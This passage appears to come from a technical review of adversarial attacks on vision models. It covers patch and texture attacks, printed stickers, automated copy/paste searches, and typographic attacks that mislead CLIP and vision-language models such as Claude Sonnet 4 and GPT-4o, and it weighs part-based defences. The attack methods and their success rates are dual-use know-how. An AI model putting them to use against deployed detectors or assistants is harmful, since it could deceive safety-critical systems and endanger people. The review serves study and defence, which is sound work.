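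Kimhi and colleagues counted any change of label, not only a change to "plate" or "electric guitar", and they report no comparison with a plain square of the same size. Some of the errors may therefore come from the patch covering an important detail. Others may come from photographs so close to the boundary between two labels that at least one of thousands of patch positions was bound to change the label. They also report about 110 million predictions, less than 1% of the placements their design implies, so the maps probably cover only a sample of the photographs.

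The team then tested a quick way to position the patch without access to the classifier. A separate segmentation network finds the object, and the patch goes where it covers as much of the object as possible. This raised ResNet-50's error rate with the "plate" patch from 39% to 46%. The increase suggests that covering the object contributes to the effect, although Karmon and colleagues' corner patches show that a patch can work without doing so.

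### Vision transformers

The squares into which a vision transformer divides an image are often 16 pixels wide. The network repeatedly updates its description of each one:

new description of square i = sum over squares j of a(i, j) × description of square j

A single square can have a large influence even though the attention weights a(i, j) are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates the weights from the image, so an attacker can design a patch that receives a large share of the attention.

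Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the transformer DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 of similar size that they had trained the same way. In each image, they replaced one 16-by-16-pixel square, about 0.5% of the area, with a pattern optimised for that image. This fooled the transformer in 61.5% of cases and the ResNet in 30.6%. With two squares, the figures were 95.4% and 59.3%.

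The transformer was more vulnerable than the ResNet to attack but less vulnerable to accidental damage. When noise, blur and similar distortions affected 160 of the 196 squares, the transformer made errors on 22.1% of photographs and the ResNet on 43.4%. Attention maps suggest this is because the transformer paid less attention to squares with accidental damage and more to those under attack. Gu and colleagues supported this explanation by testing a network that also divides images into squares but has no attention, which was about as robust as the ResNet. Making the transformer's attention weights more even also reduced the attack's success.

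*Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable than convolutional networks to an attack that exploits attention, but which architecture was more vulnerable depended on how densely and how strongly the attack altered each square. A finding that one architecture is more robust may therefore hold only for a certain kind of patch.

Gu and colleagues optimised patches for single photographs. When they moved a patch by one pixel, it no longer lined up with the network's squares and fooled DeiT-small less than 0.3% of the time. In *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, Shao (2023) instead trained a small network to produce universal patches that work at random positions. The table shows how often these patches produced the target label.

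| Network | 48 × 48 pixels (4.6% of the image) | 64 × 64 pixels (8.2%) | 80 × 80 pixels (12.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 6.7% | 69.6% | 97.1% |
| ViT-L/16, a larger version | 2.7% | 64.3% | 88.7% |
| Swin-B | 59.5% | 96.8% | 99.6% |

Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, was the easiest to fool. But Gu and colleagues had found Swin models about as robust as convolutional networks, and more robust than other transformers, against patches optimised for single images. Local attention may weaken a small patch optimised for one image without stopping a larger universal patch.

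*Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches with simulated creases, like those in clothing, on four transformers that decided whether a picture showed a person. The attack technique came from work on convolutional networks. Its success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, and the study attributes much of this variation to the data and methods used in pre-training.

### Adversarial training against patches and textures

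Yang and colleagues also attacked a network that had been adversarially trained against whole-image perturbations and kept 45.5% accuracy under a strong attack of that kind. Plain coloured patches covering an average of 0.48% of the image reduced its accuracy to zero. That is less than a tenth of the area needed against an ordinary ResNet-50.

A low success rate for patches developed on other networks is weak evidence of robustness. Pintor and colleagues tested ten fixed patches on 127 networks and found that the adversarially trained ones made errors but almost never gave the target label. Those patches had been developed on other networks. When Yang and colleagues let their attack adapt to an adversarially trained network, textured patches covering 13.4% of the image produced the target label in 94.6% of cases.

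The obvious remedy is to train on patches. Li, Zhu and colleagues did this in *PBCAT* (2025) for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. Their method adds a patch to about half of the boxes in the training images, keeps the half of the patch's area where changes affect the detector most, and faintly perturbs the whole image. They tested it mainly on attacks that hide people from the detector, either with a patch or with clothing covered in an adversarial texture, such as AdvTexture's repeating pattern or AdvCaT's imitation camouflage.

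The table gives average precision, a score that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. The attacks were adaptive.

| Training of the detector | Patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Whole-image perturbations only | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

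Training on simple square patches alone gave no useful protection, even against patches. Whole-image training worked better, and combining the two worked best, though it lowered the score on unattacked photographs from the patch test by less than one percentage point. Ten other defences scored no more than 6% against either kind of clothing. PBCAT's advantage varied, since a transformer-based detector trained with it scored only 16.8% against AdvTexture.

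These results only cover attacks that remove evidence of an object. The clothing attacks didn't try to make the detector report objects that weren't there, so a detector that still finds a person in adversarial clothing may report a car when shown a counterfeit wheel. It is also unclear how well the method would carry over to classifiers, where the patch can lie outside the object.

### Printed patches

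Nearly all of these figures come from digital tests, in which researchers pasted the patch into an image file or rendered it on a computer model of a person. A printed patch also has to work despite colour changes from printing and differences in lighting and camera angle.

In a demonstration, Brown and colleagues placed a printed "toaster" sticker on a table next to a banana. The output of VGG-16, a network they had used to make the sticker, changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. On a phone app they hadn't trained against, the sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. They advise keeping it within 20 degrees of upright.

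Shao photographed printed patches indoors and outdoors, including bent ones, and showed that they can fool ViT-B/16, but gave examples rather than a success rate. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that a sticker on the camera lens produced the target label in an average of 52% of cases on real video. This result covers only five pairs of true and target classes, and the sticker was on the lens rather than in the scene. In the same study's digital test, with 50 randomly chosen targets, the figure was 33%.

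Patches optimised over random transformations still need physical tests. *AdvScene* (2026) points out that a printed patch stays fixed while distance, viewpoint and the target's pose change, so a handful of photographs can't show how reliable it is. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that its patches remained effective after printing and in real scenes.

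A pilot test in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) had more mixed results. The researchers printed a patch designed to disrupt the recognition of bottles and photographed it under four conditions. The detector labelled the original bottle a chair in one photograph and a television monitor in another. It labelled two new bottles correctly, with 41% and 81% confidence, but misplaced their bounding boxes.

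The physical evidence for PBCAT is four existing videos of people in adversarial clothing. The trained detector found the people in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient for judging a defence, because printing usually weakens an attack. That is reasonable for an attack optimised digitally and then printed, but it doesn't cover an attacker who adjusts the patch after seeing how it performs in front of the camera.

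## Real objects, written words and natural photographs as misleading cues

It is hard to know what in an optimised patch misled the network, because the patch can contain patterns that people don't notice. Anyone can name what is in a photograph of a baseball or a handwritten word, so experiments with such everyday material are the most direct test of whether a recognisable fragment can stand in for an object.

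### Part detectors in an ordinary network

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked for part detectors among the individual neurons of InceptionV1, the 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet. To find out what a neuron detects, they optimised an image until the neuron responded strongly, and collected the ImageNet photographs that it responded to most. They also tried artificial images, such as curves at different angles, and read the weights connecting the neuron to the layers before and after it. For example, they used the weights to check that a supposed dog-head detector takes its input from detectors of eyes, snouts and fur.

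The weights also show whether the arrangement of parts matters. A neuron's response at one place in the image is

response = max(0, constant + sum over features i and positions k of w(i, k) × a(i, k))

where a(i, k) is the strength of an earlier feature i at position k within the region the neuron looks at, and w(i, k) is the weight for that feature at that position. A positive weight means that the feature raises the response when it appears there, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by looking for windows at the top of its region and wheels at the bottom. The network therefore learned a simple arrangement check from whole-image labels alone.

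As in the deformable part model, the check isn't strict, so a very strong wheel signal could make up for missing windows. The positions are also relative to the neuron's own region, and the network applies the same neuron across the image, so a small picture of a car would pass the check even if it appeared in the sky.

The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which Olah and colleagues call superposition. They believe this saves neurons, and that later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. An attacker can use a sticker to make them appear together. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although these have no obvious feature in common.

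Olah and colleagues describe their general claims as speculative and their evidence that other networks learn the same features as anecdotal. Finding a car detector also doesn't show how much the final label depends on it. Testing that requires changing the picture and seeing whether the label changes.

### The baseball and the great white shark

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, had already done this with the same network. They took the feature vector at one random position in each of a million ImageNet images, grouped similar vectors on a map, and generated a picture of what each group represents. They estimated how much a feature vector h contributes to a class as

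contribution ≈ h · (gradient of the class score with respect to h)

To compare two classes, the researchers arranged the features by how much more each contributed to one class than to the other. One feature that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" appeared to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball, so they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. A small baseball changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

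Carter and colleagues call this a multi-use feature, meaning a detector that reacts to different things that look alike. The detector responds to the ball's stitching as it would to a mouth, and the whale's body presumably supplies the rest of the evidence for a large sea animal. The researchers identified the feature before predicting the error, which makes their explanation more convincing than one devised afterwards. Pasting in a ball without stitching would test the explanation more strictly.

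In a similar case, the network seemed to use its steam-locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks, and adding something like a locomotive to a picture of a snorkel moved the label towards "scuba diver". Adding noodles to a frying pan shifted the label towards "wok", though less effectively. Noodles aren't part of a wok and don't look like one, but the researchers suspect that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans. A pasted object can therefore mislead a network through context as well as by resembling a part.

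For each example, the team tested ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches produced the intended label in about 40% of photographs, and in about 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a square of random noise to check that it didn't work merely by covering the original object. However, they had chosen examples that looked promising, and not every pair of classes yielded a working patch. They also note that optimised patches are far more reliable.

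### An automated search for misleading objects

Carter and colleagues found their examples by inspecting maps of features. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search with a method called SNAFUE. Given a source class and a target class, it works as follows:

1. An image generator produces 30 synthetic patches, optimised to make the network label any source photograph as the target. The program keeps the ten most effective.
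2. The program passes these ten patches and 265,457 natural images through the network and records the feature vector of each in the layer just before the final scores.
3. It ranks the natural images by how closely their vectors match those of the synthetic patches. It discards any image for which the target is among the network's ten likeliest labels, and keeps the 300 closest matches.
4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 source photographs and keeps the ten that most increase the network's confidence in the target.

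The measure of closeness in the third step is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

The search compares the pattern of features in two vectors, u and v, and ignores their overall strength. It also gives more weight to the synthetic patches that worked best and to the features they share. The synthetic patches thus show which internal features lead to the wrong label, and the search finds ordinary photographs with similar features.

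The target was a ResNet-18, a small network from the mid-2010s, and each pasted image covered about 15% of the picture. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet successes the team knew of, including three by Carter and colleagues, usually with objects similar to the originals. Three of the nine had each worked on only one photograph, and for these SNAFUE had to fool only that photograph.

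The researchers then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused with it. They also tried 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with items of clothing as sources and traffic objects such as fire engines as targets. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs the network labelled as the target with the patch, minus the share it labelled as the target without the patch.

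| Classes | Patches counted | Patches with a success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Best patch for each of 5,000 pairs | 963 of 5,000 (19%) |
| Related | All ten patches for each pair | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| Related | Control: pieces of target-class photographs | 10.4% |
| Unrelated | All ten patches for each of 100 pairs | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

Related classes are easier to attack because they share most of their evidence. A tandem bicycle already has the wheels and frame of a tricycle, so a patch needs to add only a detail that changes the classification. In SNAFUE's results, this detail was a young child. An apron offers almost no evidence for "fire engine", so the patch would have to supply nearly all of it while the apron remains visible. Synthetic patches still succeeded on more than half of the source photographs. Natural patches occasionally worked too, and for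 87 of the 100 unrelated pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph.

The researchers took the control patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them as strictly as SNAFUE's own patches. Only about one in ten worked at least half the time, even between related classes. So a real piece of the target object is usually too weak a cue to outweigh the evidence for the object already in the picture. Brown and colleagues' picture of a real toaster was also a weak cue. Some part-based designs may be even harder to mislead this way, and a later section describes a compositional model that ignored pasted wheels.

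Many patches succeeded without imitating parts. Patches of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, which Casper and colleagues attribute to biases in the training photographs. In other cases the network seemed to equate different things, such as parallel lines with spatulas, or black and white birds with killer whales. Sometimes the patches resembled the target, as when pictures of African elephants made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants. For some pairs, the team couldn't tell which feature of the patches mattered.

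These success rates don't apply to an object that happens to be in the scene. Each patch was one of ten selected from more than a quarter of a million candidates, and the 19% counts only the best of those ten. The team chose the patches using all 50 validation photographs of each source class and seems to have calculated the success rates on the same photographs, so the patches may do less well on new ones. But an attacker can also search for the best patch, and the results improved as the researchers screened more candidates. The 19% is therefore a rough guide to what this search can achieve between related classes on an old network. No one appears to have published a comparable search on a recent classifier.

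### Written words

Some newer models can also mistake a written word for the thing it names. To classify an image, CLIP, the image-and-text model from the suppression experiments, converts the image and each candidate label into vectors and chooses the label whose vector is closest to the image's. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, Goh and colleagues first described the resulting weakness in 2021. When they attached a handwritten label to an object, CLIP classified the object as the thing named on the label. These typographic attacks require no computer or access to the model.

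In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated word lies next to an object, for example a clock beside the word "taxi". As a control, they digitally covered the writing with the colour of the note. The note hides the same amount of the scene in both versions, so any difference in results comes from the writing. The models had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

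The writing reduced the accuracy of 99 CLIP-type models by an average of 26 percentage points, and larger notes reduced it more. The table shows two of these models, followed by vision-language models, which combine an image encoder with a large language model and answer questions in words.

| Model | Accuracy with the word covered | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
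| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first CLIP model classified images by the written word about twice as often as by the object. Both LLaVA models use that model as their image encoder, yet the larger one was right far more often, so a stronger language model can apparently correct much of the encoder's error. Size doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Llama 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, reached only 71.0%. Training data also matters, as versions of one CLIP architecture ranged from 68.4% to 91.8% depending on the images and texts they were trained on.

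The commercial models did best, but they date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may do better or worse. The two-way choice is also artificial, because in normal use a model could answer that it sees a clock and a note that says "taxi".

These results don't make clear whether the models respond to the word's meaning or its appearance. Lettering can act as a texture cue, as in BagNet's "book jacket" errors. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, separated the two possibilities by editing the text in 600 attacked images and asking two vision-language models the same questions. Some edits kept the word but changed its appearance, for example by blurring it, rotating it or changing the font. Others removed or changed the meaning by deleting the text, scrambling its characters or substituting a vaguer word.

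| Version of the image | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Misleading text unchanged | 57.1% |
| Appearance changed, meaning kept | 64.6% |
| Meaning changed or removed | 86.6% |
| No added text | 88.9% |

The words' meaning therefore accounts for most of the effect. The comparison is imperfect because the third row averages over very different edits, some of which removed the writing altogether. But in a further test, readable words unrelated to the question had little influence on the answer. A typographic attack is thus a different kind of misleading cue from the baseball, because the word "taxi" shares no visual features with a taxi.

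Each layer of CLIP's vision transformer has several attention heads, which gather information from different parts of the image. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates heads in the later layers that pass information about written text to the vector that represents the whole image. It reports that disabling these heads improved performance on ImageNet-100 pictures with misleading text by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on normal pictures by less than 1%.

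*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that many of CLIP's attention heads specialise in either objects or text. Images that strongly activate a text head may share only similar words. Redirecting the text heads' attention away from the image improved accuracy by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four sets of attacks, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%.

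These methods require access to the model's internals. When that access is unavailable, Lu and colleagues create two versions of the image, each with the suspicious text replaced by a different irrelevant word, and accept a new answer only if the model gives it for both. On four vision-language models, including GPT-4.1-mini, this corrected 67.9% to 75.0% of the errors that the attacks had caused. It made wrong only 0.5% to 1.1% of the answers that had been right despite the attack.

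Written words can mislead part-based classifiers that use a CLIP-type encoder to find parts. Such a classifier might mistake a sticker with the word "wheel" on it for a wheel, and a sticker in the right place could also pass a check on how the parts are arranged.

### Errors that nobody engineered

Ordinary photographs can cause similar mistakes without any pasting or writing. Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected such photographs for object detectors in *Natural Adversarial Objects*. They ran EfficientDet-D7, then a leading detector, on OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million labelled photographs, and found 43,860 images where the detector was more than 80% confident but disagreed with the existing labels. Human annotators then removed images with wrong labels and those whose objects were blurred, partly hidden or otherwise hard to recognise. This left 7,934 images in which the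 detector had made a confident mistake about an obvious object.

The detector labelled a shark as an aeroplane, a coin as a clock, and yellow petals as a bunch of bananas. The researchers point out that the shark's fin looks like the tail of an aeroplane. When the detector labelled a ceiling fan as an aeroplane, it relied on the blades and made little use of the lights in the middle or the indoor setting. Many of these objects, including the shark, don't belong to any of the 80 categories that the detector had learned, so the correct output would have been no detection.

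The team tested how much the arrangement of parts mattered by swapping randomly chosen pieces of the image within the detector's box three times. The detector still labelled the shark an "aeroplane". Such swaps lowered its confidence only modestly, both across the dataset and on ordinary test photographs.

Lau and colleagues conclude that detectors depend too much on local texture and small parts. The swaps don't separate the effect of texture from that of parts, because a piece may contain an entire fin, and three swaps may leave much of the outline in place. Still, the error can persist after considerable rearrangement, so the detector didn't need a complete aeroplane shape.

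In another test, the researchers cut out the detected objects and placed them on six new backgrounds, including a beach, a forest and the sky. The confidence of the detector, a Mask R-CNN, changed very little. Ignoring the background protects a detector from misleading scenery, but it also means the detector doesn't treat an underwater background as evidence that an object isn't an aeroplane.

The table shows mean average precision, which is the precision score described earlier, averaged over all categories. MSCOCO is the standard test collection for these detectors. The scores in the last column include no penalty for labelling objects outside MSCOCO's 80 categories.

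| Detector | MSCOCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Same, without penalty for unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost about three quarters of its score, but its own mistakes determined which photographs entered the dataset. This probably explains why it scored below the smaller D4, which is weaker on MSCOCO. The other detectors played no part in the selection, so their results are better evidence of a shared weakness. However, Faster R-CNN's entire loss disappears in the last column, which suggests that its main problem was with objects in categories it was not trained on.

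These photographs show that confident errors of this kind occur without an attacker, but not how often. The collection consists of errors, so it would look much the same whether the detector failed on one photograph in ten or one in ten thousand. If the search covered all 1.9 million images, the 7,934 that remained are about 0.4% of them. This isn't the detector's error rate, because the search ignored less confident mistakes and objects that the detector missed, and the annotators discarded difficult images. Estimating how often these errors occur in a particular use would require a random sample of photographs from that setting, with every error counted and its cause examined.

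## Attack tests on classifiers that segment objects into parts

Some classifiers first divide an object into named parts, then choose a label using only the resulting map. Unlike the networks in the previous two sections, these classifiers have to recognise parts. Two research groups built such classifiers at about the same time and attacked them.

Every attack that they reported was a whole-image perturbation. Neither group tested a patch, so their results are only indirect evidence about stickers.

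### From photograph to part map

The model of Sitawarin and colleagues has two stages. The first is DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network built around a ResNet-50. For each pixel, it calculates one score for every kind of part and one for the background. An operation called softmax then turns the scores at that pixel into shares that add up to 1:

share of part i = exp(score of part i) / sum over all parts and the background j of exp(score of j)

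However extreme a score the attacker produces at one pixel, that pixel can't contribute more than 1 to any part.

The second stage is a very small classifier with two main versions. The "downsampled" version averages each part's shares within each cell of a 4 by 4 grid. For example, a bird's head in the top left corner becomes a high number in the top left cell of the head map. A network with one convolutional layer and two further layers then turns these 16 numbers per part into a label.

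The "bounding-box" version describes each part by five numbers: a score, the position of its centre across and down the image, and its spread in each direction. The vertical centre and spread are

centre = sum over rows h of p(h) × h

spread = square root of [ sum over rows h of p(h) × (h − centre)² ]

where p(h) is the fraction of the part that lies in row h. The horizontal values use columns in the same way. The score is an average over the foreground, but the published formula averages the raw pixel scores instead of the capped shares. If the program follows the formula exactly, a few extreme pixels could still inflate a part's score, and the cap protects only its position and spread. The paper also lists the score as a number between 0 and 1, which an average of raw scores need not be, so the program may contain a further step.

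Both stages learn together from a combined loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − c) × classification loss + c × segmentation loss

The first term penalises a wrong object label, and the second penalises wrong part labels, averaged over the pixels. The constant c sets their relative weight. In adversarial training, the program searches for the perturbation that most increases the classification loss, then calculates both losses on the perturbed image.

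### Results under AutoAttack

The researchers measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In these tests, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, written 8/255. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one without a target and one towards particular wrong labels. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores and tries random changes in square regions. Unlike adversarial patches, these squares must stay within the 8/255 limit. Attacked accuracy is the share of photographs that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

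Ordinary adversarial training improves attacked accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered photographs. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, lets the developer choose a compromise:

loss = classification loss on the original image + β × difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images

β sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, with larger values favouring robustness. For the part models, the researchers added the segmentation loss on the attacked image.

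The main test used Part-ImageNet, a collection of 24,095 photographs with outlined parts, grouped into 11 broad classes such as quadrupeds and reptiles.

| Training | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacked images | ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| No attacked images | Part model, downsampled | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| No attacked images | Part model, bounding-box | 95.4% | 0.0% |
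| Ordinary adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Part model, downsampled | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | Part model, bounding-box | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| TRADES | Part model, downsampled | 90.9% | 19.8% |
| TRADES | Part model, bounding-box | 90.8% | 24.1% |

The first three rows show that recognising parts gave no protection by itself. Without adversarial training, the part models failed on every photograph, just as the ResNet-50 did.

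Under ordinary adversarial training, the part models' advantage was almost entirely in clean accuracy, partly because of how the researchers selected the models. They tried several values of c and reported a part model whose accuracy under attack was comparable with the ResNet-50's. For TRADES they matched clean accuracy instead, so the advantage appeared as robustness.

The size of the gain also depends on the trade-off chosen between clean accuracy and robustness. At about 91% clean accuracy, the bounding-box model was 16 percentage points ahead of the ResNet-50 under attack. At about 88%, it scored 35.3% under attack and the ResNet-50 scored 22.9%. At about 85%, the scores were 39.0% and 27.5%. When trained with TRADES, the bounding-box model also beat the ResNet-50 under attack on two other datasets. It scored 63.0% against 52.5% at telling people from vehicles in street scenes, and 29.5%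 against 12.6% on five classes from PASCAL-Part, where its clean accuracy was also 8 points higher.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked in several ways that they hadn't underestimated the attacker. When they raised the limit to 32/255, accuracy fell below 2%, as it should if the attacks work properly. They also attacked the segmenter directly, for example by first forcing it towards the part map of a wrong class and then attacking the final label. The best of these attacks left the bounding-box model with 43.3% accuracy on Part-ImageNet, which is higher than under AutoAttack. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, was weaker than the gradient-based attacks and left the downsampled model with 71.0%. If it had been stronger, the gradients would have been suspect.

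The segmenter's robustness also comes from adversarial training. Attacks on it reduced the share of correctly labelled pixels to less than 10% without this training, but only to between 62% and 66% with it. A stronger attack might lower these figures further, as Halmosi and colleagues found for other segmentation models.

### The contribution of the part labels

A part model differs from a ResNet-50 in its design and in the extra labels it learns from. Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same design with less label information to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives results for ordinary adversarial training. All the part models in it are downsampled versions except the one trained on part centres.

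| Classifier | Extra training labels | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model | None | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model | Outline of the whole object | 83.5% | 39.2% |
| Part model, bounding-box | Centre of each part | 82.6% | 39.7% |
| Part model | Box around each part | 84.1% | 39.7% |
| Part model | Outline of each part | 85.6% | 39.4% |

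The design accounts for the small gain in accuracy under attack. The part labels add nothing to that gain, but they raise clean accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Outlines of whole objects provide most of this benefit, so much of it may come from learning to separate the object from its background. The researchers made this comparison only with ordinary adversarial training. The labels may matter more with TRADES, where the part models gained most under attack. The section on mathematical limits describes a theory of why finer labels could help.

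People don't need to outline the parts in every training photograph. When they did so for only 10% of the photographs and another segmentation model labelled the rest, the downsampled model reached 84.9% accuracy on clean images and 39.8% under attack.

The researchers also reduced the grid in the downsampled version from 4 by 4 to a single cell, so that the small classifier received the amount of each part in the image but not its location. With the other settings unchanged, both versions scored 83.9% on clean images and 39.9% under attack. The second stage therefore gained nothing measurable from the arrangement of parts in this test. If the segmenter labelled a patch in the sky as a wheel, the single-cell version would count this counterfeit part like any other wheel. Only the segmenter could still check the arrangement, because it may use a region's surroundings to decide what the region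 shows.

The researchers also tried giving the small classifier the photograph along with the part map. Clean accuracy fell to between 72.7% and 82.6%, depending on c, and attacked accuracy didn't improve, even though the classifier could have learned to ignore the photograph. This supports the decision to give the classifier only the part map.

### Renamed parts and the texture test

As described in the first section, successful attacks on the bounding-box model gave parts the wrong names but left their outlines intact. In most part models, the segmenter labelled more than 80% of pixels correctly in clean images and about 70% in attacked ones. The segmentation map was also wrong in most misclassified images, which confirms that the class label depends on it.

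Stable outlines are of little help to the small second-stage classifier, because it receives only a coarse grid or five numbers per part, and neither preserves contours. If an attack makes the segmenter label a turtle's parts as a bird's, the classifier can at best detect that their sizes and positions are unusual for a bird. A patch that depicts a fake part would be a different case, because it includes that part's outline. The experiments don't show whether the segmenter would reject such a part.

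Part models also did better when texture was misleading. On Part-ImageNet photographs repainted in other styles, as in Stylized-ImageNet, the bounding-box model was 45.7% accurate and the ResNet-50 was 40.6% accurate. The difference was larger than the variation between ten training runs. However, these models were trained without attacked images, and models trained that way scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. Adversarial training did provide robustness, but it brought no improvement on the texture test. A higher score on the texture test is therefore poor evidence of resistance to attack.

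Li and colleagues found a similar shift with ROCK, the model that applies hand-written rules to a part map. They gave it pictures with the shape of a person and the texture of a dog, and allowed only those two answers. ROCK answered "person" for 45.9% of the pictures, compared with 22.8% for a ResNet-50. ROCK relied less on texture than the ResNet-50, but still answered "dog" slightly more often than "person".

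### ROCK and the step without a gradient

ROCK replaces the small classifier with a calculation that people can read:

1. The segmenter, a modified ResNet-50, divides the image into 28 by 28 cells. For each cell it estimates the probability of every part of every category, and of background.
2. For one category at a time, the program labels each cell with that category's most probable part. It labels the cell as background if background is at least as probable as all of the category's parts together.
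3. It keeps the largest connected area for each part and discards smaller ones as likely false alarms.
4. It checks which parts touch. The rules for a bird, for example, connect the body to the head, wings, tail and feet.
5. It adds up the evidence for every rule that the image satisfies, and the category with the highest score becomes the label.

The score of a category is

score = sum over satisfied rules r of N(r) × P(r) / sum over all the category's rules r of N(r)

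where N(r) is how often the rule applied in the training photographs. P(r) is the sum, over the cells of the two parts, of the probability of the category's most likely part. A link between head and body thus counts for more than one that photographs seldom show.

ROCK has no usable gradient because the check in the fourth step gives only a yes or no. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the answer the same, but the answer flips suddenly when two parts separate. Several earlier defences seemed robust only because of such effects, known as gradient obfuscation, and attackers later found ways around them.

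Li and colleagues designed five attacks for ROCK, four of them to corrupt the part map. The first of these four was meant to make the map's labels wrong in any way, the second to make the map match that of another photograph, the third to turn everything into background, and the fourth to scatter random part labels so that no large areas formed. The fifth attack skipped the yes-or-no check and followed the gradient of the rest of the score.

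The table shows results for ROCK after ordinary adversarial training, on ten PASCAL-Part categories with a perturbation limit of 8/255. AutoAttack also needs gradients, so the team supplied the gradients from its own strongest attack.

| Attack on ROCK | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Everything becomes background | 42.5% |
| Part map of another photograph | 42.4% |
| Any wrong part labels | 41.9% |
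| Random part labels | 40.1% |
| Yes-or-no check skipped | 29.0% |
| AutoAttack with substitute gradients | 26.8% |

A ResNet-50 with the same kind of training kept 27.5% of its answers correct under a standard gradient attack and 25.4% under AutoAttack. The difference between ROCK and the ResNet-50 under AutoAttack was only 1.4 percentage points, although the first four attacks alone would have made ROCK seem far more robust. ROCK's training on images made with the random-label attack partly explains this contrast.

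With stronger adversarial training based on TRADES, ROCK's advantage was larger. On 125 categories from Part-ImageNet, it kept 17.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, versus 11.5% for the ResNet-50. When both used a larger network, the figures were 20.4% and 14.2%. Without adversarial training, ROCK kept 23.3% accuracy on the ten-category test at a limit of only 1/255, while the best ordinary network kept 3.9%. At 2/255, ROCK's accuracy fell to 5.7%.

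Li and colleagues also removed the components of ROCK one at a time. At a limit of 1/255 on the ten-category test, a version that segmented whole objects kept 14.4% accuracy. Segmenting parts without applying rules raised this to 19.4%, adding unweighted rules raised it to 27.5%, and weighting the rules by frequency raised it to 28.2%. The rules made a substantial difference, but they also introduce the step without a gradient, so it is unclear from these measurements whether they make recognition more robust or make the model harder to attack.

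One comparison suggests that the inflation isn't extreme. RayS needs no gradients, so the yes-or-no check doesn't block it in the same way. At 2/255, ROCK kept 46.1% accuracy on the ten categories under RayS but only 5.7% under AutoAttack, so the substitute gradients must be a useful guide. An attack written specifically for ROCK could still be stronger, so the warning of an overestimate still applies. Li and colleagues already gave that warning in the 2024 version of *PartImageNet++*, and they compare their new model with ROCK's original figures.

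### Part labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes

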